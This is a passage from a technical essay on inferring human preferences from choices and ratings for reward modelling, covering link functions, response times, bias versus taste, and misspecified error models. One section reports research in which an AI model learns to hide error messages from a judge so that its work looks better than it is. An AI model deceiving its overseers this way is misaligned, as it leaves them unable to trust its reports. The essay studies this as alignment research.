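Song and colleagues show that we may not be able to infer the strength of a preference from choices when the features vary too little. Suppose wine A is worth 1 euro more to the person than wine B, and the noise is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1. In every comparison, one wine is between 2 and 5 euros cheaper than the other. The person then always buys the cheaper wine, because the price difference outweighs the preference for A and the noise combined. Any utility gap between 0 and 1 euro predicts these same choices, so we can't infer from them whether A is worth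 10 cents more or 1 euro more.

Smaller price differences solve the problem. At equal prices the person always buys A, and if B is 2 euros cheaper, they always buy B. In between, the share of purchases that go to A falls steadily as B gets cheaper, passing 50% when B is 1 euro cheaper. That crossing point reveals how much more the person values A than B, and the way the share falls reveals the distribution of the noise.

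Song and colleagues prove that their estimates approach the true values as the number of items grows, even if people compare each pair only a few times. But the proof requires comparisons of every pair. Reward-model data are much sparser, since most answers are compared with only one other answer.

An analyst can also compromise by assuming a flexible family of curves. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, simulated 40 people who weighed up five features of each option and made logistic errors. Their main experiment showed that a learner needs fewer questions if people can say that they are indifferent or torn between two options. To show that this advantage doesn't depend on telling the learner the right curve, they added a version in which the learner knew only that the noise was a mixture of three normal distributions, and had to infer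 the mixture along with the five weights from 100 answers. Such a mixture includes Thurstone's normal curve as a special case and can closely approximate a logistic curve, although its tails are thinner. This made the test fairly easy, and a lopsided or stepped link function would have been harder.

### Training language models with an unknown link function

When people compare chatbot answers, the analyst usually has no short list of features that determine utility. Kallus gets the index from the language model itself. Developers generally want the model with the highest average utility that doesn't drift too far from the original one. If π₀(y) is the probability that the original model gives answer y to a prompt, and π(y) is the probability under the best model within that limit, then

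u(y) = λ × log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + a constant for the prompt,

where λ is a positive number that depends on how much drift the developers allow. The constant cancels when people compare two answers to the same prompt, and the unknown link function can absorb λ. The chance that one answer beats another therefore depends only on the difference between their log ratios, which serves as the index.

Suppose the original model gave each of two answers a probability of 10%, and training changes these to 20% and 5%. The logs of the new-to-original probability ratios differ by log 4, or 1.39, which is the pair's index. With a multiplier of 1, DPO, which assumes a logistic link, predicts that the first answer wins 80% of the time. Kallus's approach predicts only that the first answer wins as often as the favoured answer in any other pair with the same index, and at least as often as the favoured answer in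 pairs with a smaller index.

This is enough to find the best model if people compare enough answers to the same prompt, because gaps add up. The gap between A and C is the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. Suppose an analyst stretched the scale so that gaps of 1 stayed at 1 but gaps of 2 became 3. Two gaps of 1 would then have to add up to 3. Multiplying every gap by the same number is the only change that avoids such contradictions, and it doesn't matter because the limit on drift determines the scale. The argument requires at least three answers per prompt, with gaps of many different sizes.

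Kallus adapts three of the econometric estimators:

| Method | Adapted from | Treatment of the link function | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSPO | Cosslett | Fits the best rising curve | Reaches the best model eventually, at an unknown rate |
| OSPO | Klein and Spady | Averages choices with a similar index | Known rate |
| RSPO | Han | Avoids the curve by ranking comparisons | Known rate, sometimes much slower |

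For one class of flexible models, the guarantees imply that halving the error takes about 16 times as much data with OSPO and about 4,000 times as much with RSPO. OSPO can't distinguish a set of utilities from its reverse, so a final step checks whether the predicted winners usually win.

The guarantees cover idealised versions of the methods that find the exact optimum, which nobody can do for a neural network. In practice, RSPO uses a logistic loss on two comparisons at a time, which brings back some of the dependence on the logistic curve. All three methods also assume that every pair has the same noise, so they don't help if some comparisons are harder than their utility gaps imply. Manski's weaker assumption would allow for this, but Kallus points out that it is too weak for flexible models, because any utilities that predict the same winner in each pair fit equally well.

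Kallus tested the methods on simulated answers, using a link function that averages two logistic curves. At the largest shift between the curves in the small simulation, the better of two answers wins only 51% of the time when they are 0.5 units apart and 94% of the time when they are 2 units apart, as it would with a person who barely notices small differences but judges large ones reliably. All methods did well when the link was logistic. As the link became less logistic, DPO and RSPO got worse, PSPO stayed roughly level, and OSPO did best throughout.

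In a second test, a reward model supplied the utilities for 5,000 prompts, and the methods trained a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. The wrong link function again hurt DPO, but this time RSPO was the steadiest of the three new methods and the other two were noisy. With only four repetitions, the ranking of the three is uncertain. The experiments are fairly good evidence that a badly wrong link function harms DPO. They don't show how far real people's link functions are from logistic, because no people took part.

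### Moving in the winning direction

*Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) trains an AI system from comparisons without estimating a link function. The algorithm changes the system's parameters slightly in a random direction and has a judge compare the behaviour of the old and new versions several times. If the new version wins most of these comparisons, the algorithm takes a step in that direction. If it loses most of them, the algorithm steps the opposite way. Then it tries another random direction.

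The algorithm uses only which version won, so the size of the majority doesn't affect the step. For any increasing, symmetric link function, the version with the higher utility is more likely to win. Zhang and Ying prove that if the link is also smooth and not flat at zero, the algorithm approaches a stationary point, though it may not be the best one overall.

In this guarantee, the error from having too few votes falls with the fourth root of the number of votes per step, so halving it takes sixteen times as many. The whole error bound grows with the square root of the number of parameters, which is a serious problem for a model with billions of them.

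A majority vote can also reject a new version that is better on average, because that version may lose most individual comparisons, as in Whitfill and Slocum's medical example. More votes would only make the wrong result more certain. In the theorem, the judge avoids this problem by comparing the average quality of two large batches of behaviour, but Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people may not be able to do this accurately.

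The experiments used two simulated robots, called HalfCheetah and Hopper, with a single comparison per step. A program played the judge, using either a logistic or a straight-line link function. ZPG, an earlier method by the same researchers, also tries random directions, but assumes a logistic link and uses it to decide how far to move. The table shows the average score of the trained robots:

| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, straight line | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, straight line |
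|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |

When the judge's link was logistic, ZPG did slightly better than Sign-SZPO. With the straight-line link, ZPG's score fell by about 390 points in one case and 250 in the other, while Sign-SZPO's fell by about 50 in both, which is within the margin of error. ZPG still did far better than DPO. Zhang and Ying explain that with the wrong link function, ZPG takes steps of the wrong length but in the right direction. This kind of training can make progress as long as the sign of a preference is right, although errors in its size make training less efficient.

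### When an order is enough

A reward model that is used only to pick the best of several answers only needs to rank them correctly. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, conclude that the Bradley-Terry model is convenient for this but not necessary. They assume only that annotators are more likely to pick the better answer when the gap in utility is larger.

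They back this with a theorem that is of little use for realistic data. For example, it guarantees the right order for about three-quarters of pairs if the reward model reproduces 99.75% of the annotators' choices. No model could do that when the annotators pick the worse answer one time in six. Manski's argument is more useful. If annotators choose the better answer in every pair more than half the time, a model that agrees with as many choices as possible must have the order right.

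As an alternative to Bradley-Terry, Sun and colleagues train an ordinary classifier to predict whether an answer won its comparison, without showing it the opponent. If opponents are a random sample of answers to the same prompt, a better answer wins more often under every increasing link function, so the predicted chance of winning ranks those answers correctly. They compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 training runs with six base models and found the classifiers effective.

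The usual kind of training needs more than the order of the answers' utilities, because it maximises average utility while limiting drift from the original model. Suppose three answers are equally likely under the original model and have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. In the best trained model, the ratio of the best answer's probability to the middle one's equals the ratio of the middle one's to the worst's. If a reward model gives the answers scores of 0, 1 and 5, their order is the same, but the first ratio becomes the fourth power of the second. Changing the limit on drift can't undo this, so training produces a different model.

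Where an order is enough, one can recover it with few assumptions. Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models*, assume that every item has the same noise distribution, which must be log-concave. The normal and logistic distributions meet this condition, but distributions with heavy tails, where huge errors are fairly common, do not. The analyst also needs an upper limit V on the variance of the noise. If two items are at least ε apart in utility, the better one then ranks higher with a probability of at least

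1/2 + 1/2 × min(2/3, ε/√(6V)).

For items A and B in the running example, with a gap of 1 and a noise variance of 1, the formula gives 70%. Normal noise gives 76%, so not knowing the shape of the noise makes fairly little difference in this case. The number of rankings needed to order every such pair correctly grows roughly with V/ε², and Alovisetti and colleagues prove that no method can do much better in the worst case. The task is harder if people name only their favourite instead of ranking all the items, especially when some items are almost never chosen.

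### What a quick choice reveals

All of these methods assume that the better item wins more than half the time. This can fail if the noise is lopsided. In the earlier example, A seems better than B by 1 unit 76% of the time and worse by 5 units the rest of the time, so B is better by 0.44 units on average.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues give a natural example of lopsided noise. A person chooses between 1 euro for certain and a one-in-twenty chance of 20 euros, and their appetite for risk varies from day to day. With the paper's numbers, the person takes the certain euro 60% of the time, yet the gamble has a slightly higher average utility than the certain euro. This happens because their preference for the gamble on adventurous days is much stronger than their preference for the certain euro on cautious days.

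Response times can expose the problem because people decide faster when one option seems much better. Let D be the difference in utility that the person perceives on one occasion, positive when A seems better. The model assumes that the time taken depends only on the size of D and falls as it grows, but the analyst doesn't need to know how quickly it falls. The theorem then states that A has at least as high a utility as B, whatever the shape of the noise, if this condition holds:

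*At every time limit, the person has chosen A at least as often as B.*

The proof is short. Choices of A made within a given time are the occasions when D exceeded some value v, and choices of B made within that time are the occasions when D was below −v. If A leads at every time limit, P(D > v) is at least P(D < −v) for every v. The average of D, which is the true gap in utility, is

∫ [P(D > v) − P(D < −v)] dv, over all v from 0 upwards,

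and it can't be negative if the bracket never is.

To see how this corrects a misleading majority, add an item C with a utility halfway between those of A and B. Suppose that comparisons with C have ordinary normal noise, with a scale of 1 for each item, and that a choice takes 10/|D| seconds. The table shows what share of comparisons has ended with each choice by a given time:

| Time limit | B against C: chose B | B against C: chose C | A against B: chose A | A against B: chose B |
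|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 10% | 6% | 0% | 24% |
| 10 seconds | 29% | 19% | 76% | 24% |
| 20 seconds | 42% | 31% | 76% | 24% |
| None | 56% | 44% | 76% | 24% |

B leads C at every time limit, so B is better than C. The figures for C against A are the same, so C is better than A. B is therefore better than A, and the 76% majority for A is misleading.

The third item is essential because the theorem can't rank A and B from their direct comparison. B leads among the quick choices, but A leads overall. The theorem couldn't favour B directly, because its condition must also hold when there is no time limit, and B would then need at least half of all the choices. The response times for A and B alone are ambiguous. If the quick choices of B reflected a difference of only 2 units instead of 5, A would be better on average. Response times can therefore confirm a majority or cast doubt on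 it, but they can overturn it only with the help of other comparisons.

If the noise is symmetric, the item chosen more often is the better one, and the analyst can use response times to compare utility gaps across pairs. For each pair, there is a time by which the person has chosen the better item as often as they will ever choose the worse one. At that time, the value of |D| that separates finished from unfinished choices is exactly twice the utility gap. The earlier this time is, the larger the gap, so the analyst can sort pairs by gap size. This works even if each pair has its own noise scale, when win rates alone don't show which of two gaps is larger.

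If every pair also has the same noise distribution, response times can predict the result of a comparison that nobody has made. In the running example, B beats C 76% of the time and A beats C 92% of the time. The analyst finds the point at which B has won half of all its comparisons with C, which is 10 seconds under the times assumed above. By then, A has won 76% of all its comparisons with C, so the predicted chance that A beats B is also 76%. The analyst doesn't need to assume that the noise is normal or know how response times depend on utility.

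The 2018 paper is purely theoretical. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite older experiments as evidence that easier choices take less time. In these experiments, people named the larger of two numbers, picked their favourite colours or chose between sooner and later rewards. The evidence is strongest for tasks with a correct answer. Some of the preference studies assumed logistic noise to estimate utilities, so they can't fully support a method meant to avoid that assumption.

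### Reading time, habit and fatigue

One objection is that response times depend on much besides preference. People take longer to read long texts, slow down when they're tired and quickly pick familiar options out of habit.

The theorem about time limits still holds despite some of this because it applies to one pair at a time. Reading two long answers delays a choice of either one equally, so it doesn't affect which item leads. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also prove that, with symmetric noise, the condition still identifies the better item if a random factor stretches or shortens each response time, as long as the factor doesn't depend on how large the difference seems. Ordinary slowing from fatigue is one such factor. Even careless clicking does little harm if it favours neither item, because it adds equally to both totals.

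Habit is a more serious problem. Someone who always picks a familiar brand without thinking chooses quickly, and an analyst applying the theorem would take those quick choices as signs of a strong preference. A habit of clicking on the left is easier to handle because the analyst can randomise the items' positions.

Predictions that compare response times across pairs are less reliable, since one pair may take longer to read. Even when the texts are equally long, people may choose quickly because a difference is easy to notice, as with an obvious spelling mistake, and not because they care much about it.

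The theorem also requires many choices between the same two items, while reward-model data usually contain only one choice per pair. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) is designed for such data. It sorts the comparisons into groups within which response times should be comparable, such as comparisons by one annotator, from one session, or of texts with similar complexity. Within each group it uses only the order of the times, so a single very slow answer has little influence. The reward model then learns to give the chosen answer the higher utility and to make the gap larger where the choice was quicker.

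For a group of two comparisons, let s₁ be the predicted gap for the quicker one and s₂ the predicted gap for the slower one, each measured in favour of the chosen answer. Training maximises

[exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + 1)] × [exp(s₂) / (exp(s₂) + 1)].

The first factor is the chance that the quicker comparison comes first in a ranking by strength of preference. The second is the chance that the slower one still ranks above an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero. If the reward model predicts gaps of 1.7 for the quick choice and 0.5 for the slow one, the product is 0.42. With the gaps swapped, it's 0.17, although the ordinary Bradley-Terry likelihood is the same either way. If a group contains only one comparison, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model, so developers can include choices without a recorded time.

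ResponseRank makes few assumptions about how response times depend on preferences, but it keeps the logistic curve for the choices. It adds information about the sizes of the preference gaps, and it still needs an error model.

In simulations where each group had its own typical response speed, the method matched an ordinary Bradley-Terry model with only 61–83% as much data. The researchers generated the choices and response times in three ways, including a standard psychological model in which evidence builds up until the person decides. The advantage disappeared when they shuffled the times, so it came from the times. But the simulated times did depend on utility, and the experiments with language models don't show whether real response times would help, because Kaufmann and colleagues ranked those comparisons by agreement between annotators instead of by time.

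Grouping by annotator and text removes differences in reading speed and length, and grouping by session removes some of the effect of fatigue. Grouping can't correct for anything that varies within a group. An annotator who gets bored halfway through a session and starts clicking at random will produce the quickest choices in the group, which ResponseRank will treat as the strongest preferences.

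## Mistakes that look like preferences

Random errors cancel out over many answers. Errors that always lean the same way don't, and they can look exactly like preferences.

Suppose a person favours the longer of two chatbot answers whenever the answers are otherwise equally good. Longer answers may be worth more to them. Or they may be biased towards length, so that long answers impress them while they are judging even though the extra words are worth nothing to them.

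Write ℓ for the length of an answer and q for the value to the person of everything else about it. With a taste for length, the answer's utility is q + cℓ, where c is the strength of the taste, and the person perceives that utility plus noise. With a bias, the utility is only q, but length adds cℓ to the impression the answer makes. Either way, the person perceives

q + cℓ + noise.

Suppose a feature raises an option's perceived value by c. The person may like the feature, or may have a bias that makes options with it seem better than they are. Ratings and comparisons depend only on perceived value, so both explanations assign the same probability to every answer, as does any mixture of taste and bias that adds up to c.

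Let the person in the running example, with a noise scale of 1 and thresholds at −0.5 and 0.5, judge a long answer and a short one:

| Explanation | Utility, long answer | Utility, short answer | Boost from bias | Picks long answer | Rates long answer good | Rates short answer good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | 1 | 0 | 0 | 76% | 69% | 31% |
| Some of each | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 76% | 69% | 31% |
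| Bias | −0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 76% | 69% | 31% |

When a person favors a long answer over a short one, the long answer is better for them if they have a taste for length, but a bias toward length would mean the short one is better. This ambiguity changes the order of the items, which an unknown zero or unit never does. Collecting both ratings and comparisons doesn't resolve it, because the bias shifts both by the same amount and they agree perfectly.

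Developers who train a reward model on the Bradley-Terry likelihood treat consistent mistakes as preferences by default, because that model has no term for bias. The AI researcher Rohin Shah explained the effect in a 2020 interview with Daniel Filan. If a model assumes that all errors are random, a person making the same mistake every time is like a fair coin always landing on tails. Under that model, it is far more probable that the person wanted the result.

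### Any preferences can explain any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this problem is general. They study inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring what someone values from what they do. In their terms, a policy is a person's behaviour in every possible situation, a reward function is the person's values, and a planner is the decision procedure that turns values into behaviour. For ratings and comparisons, the policy is the list of answer probabilities, the reward function is the set of utilities, and the planner is the error model.

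Their argument has four steps:

1. A person's policy is the product of a planner and a reward function, and an observer sees neither.
2. Every reward function fits every policy, given a suitable planner.
3. Some absurd pairs of planner and reward function are among the simplest that fit.
4. The true pair is more complicated than these.

Step 2 holds because, for any policy and any reward function, we can define a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that policy. In the example, this planner is an error model that gives the long answer a 76% chance of winning whatever the utilities are. More observations can't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume the observer knows the policy perfectly. They add that an AI system can't avoid the risk of a large shortfall by acting cautiously. Whatever it does, its shortfall under some reward function that fits the person's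 behaviour is at least half the worst possible.

Scientists face a similar problem whenever they draw a curve through some points, since infinitely many curves fit, and they usually prefer a simple one. To see whether simplicity also picks out the true planner and reward function, Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. They then construct three "degenerate" pairs:

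| What the person values | How they decide | What this means for the long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | By following the policy regardless | All answers are equally good, and the person picks long ones anyway |
| Doing exactly what they do | Perfectly | Every choice is what the person wanted, slips included |
| Avoiding exactly what they do | By always taking the worst option | Every choice is the one they least wanted to make |

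Running a planner on its reward function produces the policy, so no pair that fits the policy can be much simpler than it. Each degenerate pair is close to that minimum because it consists of the policy plus a few lines of code. Measuring computing time as well as program length doesn't exclude these pairs. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect other bad pairs to take their place. The sign ambiguity also has a general form, because reversing both the planner and the reward function leaves the policy unchanged and adds only a few lines.

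They offer step 4 as a conjecture. One of their reasons for it is that human biases are so detailed. In anchoring experiments, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the true planner would have to include the size of this effect for each person and product. They also point out that people disagree about what is rational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument, so any particular division into values and mistakes contains information about whoever made it. Finally, nobody has found a simple rule for making the division, despite a very long search.

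These reasons are weaker than the rest of the argument. Human behaviour is so complicated that a complicated pair could still be the shortest description of it. If the brain contains something like a set of goals and a procedure for pursuing them, the shortest program for a person's behaviour may contain them too. Each degenerate pair would then be a few lines longer than the true one, which would count heavily against it under a prior that halves a program's probability for every extra bit. But nobody knows whether the brain works this way, and the choice of programming language could decide whether the true pair or its reverse is shorter.

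The length example doesn't depend on the conjecture, because both explanations contain the same term, cℓ, and differ only in whether it is part of the utilities or the error model. If anything, a model without a bias term is slightly simpler, so a simplicity criterion would favour treating every systematic mistake as a preference.

### Normative assumptions

People can distinguish one another's preferences from their mistakes, at least roughly, and they often agree on which is which. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions. Such assumptions are about which values are likely or what counts as roughly rational, and they can't be inferred from behaviour alone.

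*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) gives examples of normative assumptions, including that people are at least weakly rational and that they often fail to think of courses of action they have never seen. An analyst can also label a case directly, for instance by declaring the effect of social security numbers on prices a bias. Most of the error models in earlier sections rest on a normative assumption too, that people choose the better item more than half the time.

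A common proposal is to trust considered answers over hasty ones. Steinhardt and Evans, in a 2017 essay on misspecified models, describe the idea that decisions reflect people's values better when people have taken time, consulted experts or tried the options first. In the length example, an analyst could ask the person to go through both answers line by line and choose again. If the preference for the long answer disappears, the analyst classifies it as a bias. The second choice alone can't justify this, since the person may really enjoy long answers and lose sight of that when asked to be analytical. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with the use of response times, where a quick choice is a sign of a strong preference.

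Observing a person's reasoning would help only if the analyst could interpret it. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who holds an excellent hand and calls a confident opponent's bet. The player may want the money and have concluded from the cards that the opponent probably has a weaker hand. Or the player may want to flatter the opponent by losing and have concluded from the opponent's manner that the opponent has a stronger hand. These opposite motives lead to the same call. The player's reasoning would reveal the motive only to an analyst who already knew which parts of it represented the cards, the opponent's manner and winning.

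It is unclear how many normative assumptions an analyst needs. Armstrong hopes that a few labelled examples might be enough to teach an AI system what a preference is, and that it could then learn the rest from psychology papers and novels. Without that concept, the system would treat the papers as just more behaviour to predict. In Armstrong's pessimistic case, preferences and biases are too intertwined for a few examples to separate. Anchoring, for instance, is formally very close to a taste.

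In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. If their preferences are the same in both, any difference must come from bias. The same idea works for ratings and comparisons. If length has a stronger effect on a person's comparisons than on their ratings, it must be biasing at least one of them. The method assumes that preferences don't change with the question, and it misses any bias that affects both kinds of answer equally.

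### Unlimited data and wrong models

Christiano had reached a similar conclusion in 2015, in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. Suppose an analyst has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano called this the easy version of the problem because it removes every practical obstacle, but he still considered it wide open.

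Better prediction is the wrong target, because a perfect model of a person also reproduces their mistakes. An AI system that follows such a model can imitate the person but not improve on them. To do better, the system has to discard some parts of the person's behaviour. For Christiano, the error model "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair", because only the error model identifies which parts to discard.

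The point applies to reward models, which developers often test by checking how often they agree with new human choices. In the length example, a model that treats length as valuable and a model that treats it as a bias predict those choices equally well, so the test can't show which would be better for training a chatbot.

Steinhardt and Evans look at more ordinary cases, where the data are limited and the error model is misspecified. If someone walks to a café that turns out to be closed, an analyst who assumes they knew it was closed will infer that they wanted a walk. In a simulated example, a writer has nine days to finish a paper and leaves it until the last day. After six days, a model that allowed only for random noise assigned a probability near 1 to the paper not being worth the effort to the writer. A model that also allowed for people giving too much weight to immediate effort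 never assigned this a high probability.

The wrong explanation of someone's choices can predict them better than a nearly correct one. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100. The theory that they enjoy boring tasks correctly predicts what they do on 99 of the 100 days. A theory that has the right goal but makes a few small errors about how the person plans may predict less accurately. Similarly, if thorough answers are usually long, "this person likes length" predicts almost as many choices as "this person likes thoroughness", and the two theories make different predictions only for the rare answers that are long and empty.

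More varied data would settle the case of the boring task, but not the case of a smoker who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment existed. The hypothesis that this person values smoking predicts their behaviour across a wide range of imagined situations. Steinhardt and Evans think that people who reject this hypothesis do so because of what they know about addiction.

### Learning biases where the goal is known

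An analyst could try to learn a person's biases from tasks where the goal is known, then correct for them in other tasks. Rohin Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), using simulated people who moved around a grid collecting rewards. Some were short-sighted, some gave too much weight to immediate rewards, and some misjudged the risk of slipping onto the wrong square. In half of the cases, their choices also contained random noise.

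The researchers trained a neural network to imitate a person's planning on 7,000 tasks with known rewards, and then used it to infer the rewards in another 1,000. In a second version, they had no known rewards. They first trained the network to plan perfectly, and then adjusted the network and the inferred rewards together to fit the person's behaviour. They scored each method by how much of the available reward an AI system would collect if it pursued the inferred rewards:

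| Assumption about the person | Average share of the available reward |
|---|---|
| None, apart from planning the same way in every task | 2.6% |
| Plans perfectly | 67.0% |
| Plans well, with random noise | 79.7% |
| Plans almost perfectly, with biases to be learned | 86.4% |
| Has known goals in most tasks, with biases to be learned | 89.5% |

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument predicts the result in the first row. The network and the inferred rewards together reproduced the person's behaviour, but the rewards were arbitrary, and pursuing arbitrary rewards earns about zero on average.

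Learning people's biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but Rohin Shah and colleagues conclude that the gain was smaller than the loss from using a neural network, which plans only approximately. An exact calculation that assumed perfect planning did better than the network trained on known goals for all six kinds of simulated people without random noise, five of which were biased. Their conclusion is only partly convincing, because the exact calculation did badly with most of the simulated people with random noise, averaged 71.9% overall, and was not tested in a version that allowed for noise. The result may also depend on the particular network.

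The method depends on the assumption that people have the same biases in tasks with known goals as in other tasks. The researchers themselves call this assumption very strong. Suppose an analyst asks people which of two answers gives a shop's correct opening hours, finds that they lean towards the longer one, and subtracts this effect from their preferences about essays. The correction is right only if length misleads them equally in both tasks. But they may use length as a shortcut when checking facts and enjoy it in an essay, and essays have no answer key that would reveal the difference.

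Even when an experiment gives people a known goal, the experimenter has to assume that they value the rewards as intended. Filan mentions a method from economics that pays people in lottery tickets. For someone who maximises expected utility and prefers a ticket to nothing, two tickets are exactly twice as good as one, so the experimenter knows the utilities. People who misjudge probabilities may not value the tickets this way.

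A bias can make preferences easier to infer if the analyst knows about it. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person near a hole, with a larger and a smaller reward in opposite directions. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer can't tell which one is. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, revealing which one it is.

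### Staying within narrow domains

Christiano accepts that a simple error model can be good enough in a narrow domain where people behave almost rationally, and wrote in 2015 that such models had been enough so far. Driving from one place to another is such a domain, but designing a city or running a company probably isn't. Steinhardt and Evans likewise think it reasonable to treat people as fully informed when they pick their favourite photographs.

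This reply depends on people's systematic errors being small within the domain, and a narrow domain doesn't guarantee that. Summarising a text seems like a narrow task, yet *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites a study in which people evaluating AI-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. It adds that different annotators can make the same mistakes, so agreement between them doesn't show that their systematic errors are small.

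### Judges who see only part of what happened

Some systematic errors have a known cause, which an analyst can try to include in the error model. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues do this for people who judge an AI system's work without seeing all of it. In their example, an AI assistant installs software and can hide its error messages, and the person sees only a log. If the log contains no error, the person can't tell whether the assistant skipped a step or tried it, failed and hid the failure. A person who thinks hiding is unlikely will prefer the log with the hidden failure to the log that shows the error.

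Ordinary training treats this choice as a judgement of what the assistant did, but the person is judging what they believe it did. The assistant therefore learns to look good. Lang and colleagues prove that when events fully determine what the person sees, an assistant that looks as good as possible without being as good as possible must show what they call deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. Deceptive inflation means making people overestimate its work more than the best assistant would. Overjustification means sacrificing real performance to stop people underestimating its work, for example by printing long logs that the person dislikes, just to show that a step succeeded.

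If the analyst knows what the person believes on seeing each log, the analyst can treat each choice as a comparison of average utilities under those beliefs. Some ambiguity may still remain. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant switched off error messages. If the person thinks the two cases are equally likely, their choices reveal only the average of the two utilities. Utilities of 4 and 4 predict the same choices as utilities of 8 and 0. Under some of the utilities that fit the person's choices, the assistant should switch off error messages.

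In four small experiments with a simulated judge, ordinary training never found the best behaviour, while training that took the judge's beliefs into account found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck, because the judge's answers left the utilities ambiguous. They also prove that small mistakes in modelling the judge's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred utilities, provided that a correct model of those beliefs would have left no ambiguity.

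Few people form beliefs about every step an AI system takes. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore describe a person's beliefs by a few features, such as whether a task succeeded. They recall an early experiment in which people watched a simulated robot hand on video and approved because the hand seemed to be grasping a ball, though it was only in front of the ball. An analyst who knew what the viewers believed could interpret their approval as a preference for grasping the ball.

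In this model, a person's score for an item is the sum, over all features, of how strongly they believe the feature is present times how much they value it. Suppose a person always believes that long answers are thorough and short ones superficial, and scores the long ones 3 points higher. The 3 points could be for length, for thoroughness, or for any mixture of the two. If the person then recognises a short answer as thorough and scores it 2 points above the other short ones, thoroughness is worth 2 points and length 1. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the combinations of features people believe they see are varied enough to cover those that can occur.

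The crucial assumption here is that the analyst knows what the person believes, which ratings and comparisons don't reveal on their own. Armstrong points out that the impossibility result covers beliefs as well as biases. Lang and Forré relax the requirement by allowing a broader set of features, as long as a linear formula can translate them into the person's own. They suggest taking these features from inside a large AI model, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test the idea.

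An experimenter can also change people's beliefs and see whether their judgements change. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, consider a self-driving car that can take a short route along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The route a person should prefer depends on how well they think the car can drive. In a study with human participants, simple prompts about an AI system's abilities significantly changed which behaviour people preferred. To test a preference for length in a similar way, an experimenter could tell people that the extra paragraphs in a long answer only repeat earlier ones. If people then stop preferring the long answer, they had probably overestimated its content, assuming that the information changed their beliefs and not their tastes.

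### Modelling unreliable feedback

*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (Laidlaw et al., 2024 workshop paper) proposes a more general correction. Reward models often give too much weight to length, or to agreement with the user, and too little to factual correctness. The paper attributes much of this to annotators who lack the knowledge or time to judge well. It adjusts the Bradley-Terry model to account for how closely an annotator's feedback can be expected to match their true preferences. In a test where annotators were likely to be unreliable, the resulting models gave more weight to factuality than models from existing methods did.

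One simple correction would be to give each pair of answers its own reliability β, with a low value where the annotator can't check the facts. Pairs that the annotator can judge properly would then have more influence on the reward model. But a low β only reduces the weight of a misleading choice and doesn't reverse it, so a bias that also affects pairs with a high β would remain.

The correction works only if someone knows in advance which judgements to trust, and the judgements themselves don't provide that information. Deciding whether the correction succeeded also requires a normative assumption. Placing a higher value on factuality is an improvement if the annotators care about the truth but failed to check it. If they knew about the errors and still preferred the livelier answer, the correction has replaced their preferences with someone else's.

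## What a wrong error model costs

Analysts can rarely be sure of the error model, so it matters how far off the inferred utilities will be if it is wrong. Errors that the error model describes correctly do fairly little harm. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) study a simplified version of training a language model against a reward model. They find that the true utility developers can gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, if training is allowed to move the language model far enough from its starting point. This holds for error-free comparisons and for noisy ones that follow the Bradley-Terry model, with the noise changing only a constant factor. A wrong error model does more lasting damage, because collecting more answers of the same kind doesn't repair it.

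### Assuming the wrong reliability

Suppose a person follows the Bradley-Terry model with a reliability of 1, but the analyst assumes 2. If A is one unit better than B, the person picks A 73% of the time. From that rate the analyst infers a gap of only half a unit, because the probability depends only on the product of reliability and gap. The analyst therefore estimates every gap at half its true size. The order of the items and the ratios between gaps are still correct, so an analyst who has only comparisons will still rank items and judge gambles correctly.

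A wrong error model for comparisons can change which option ranks first once the analyst combines them with other data. Suppose A is 2 units better than B, and C is 1.5 units better than B, so A is the best of the three. The analyst infers the gap between A and B from comparisons, using an error model that halves it, and the gap between C and B from ratings, which the analyst interprets correctly. A then appears to be only 1 unit better than B, so the analyst ranks C first. Collecting more comparisons and ratings only makes the analyst more confident in this wrong ranking.

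A prior causes similar trouble. Let the person compare two items with a reference item that has a known utility of zero, and give both items a normal prior with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1:

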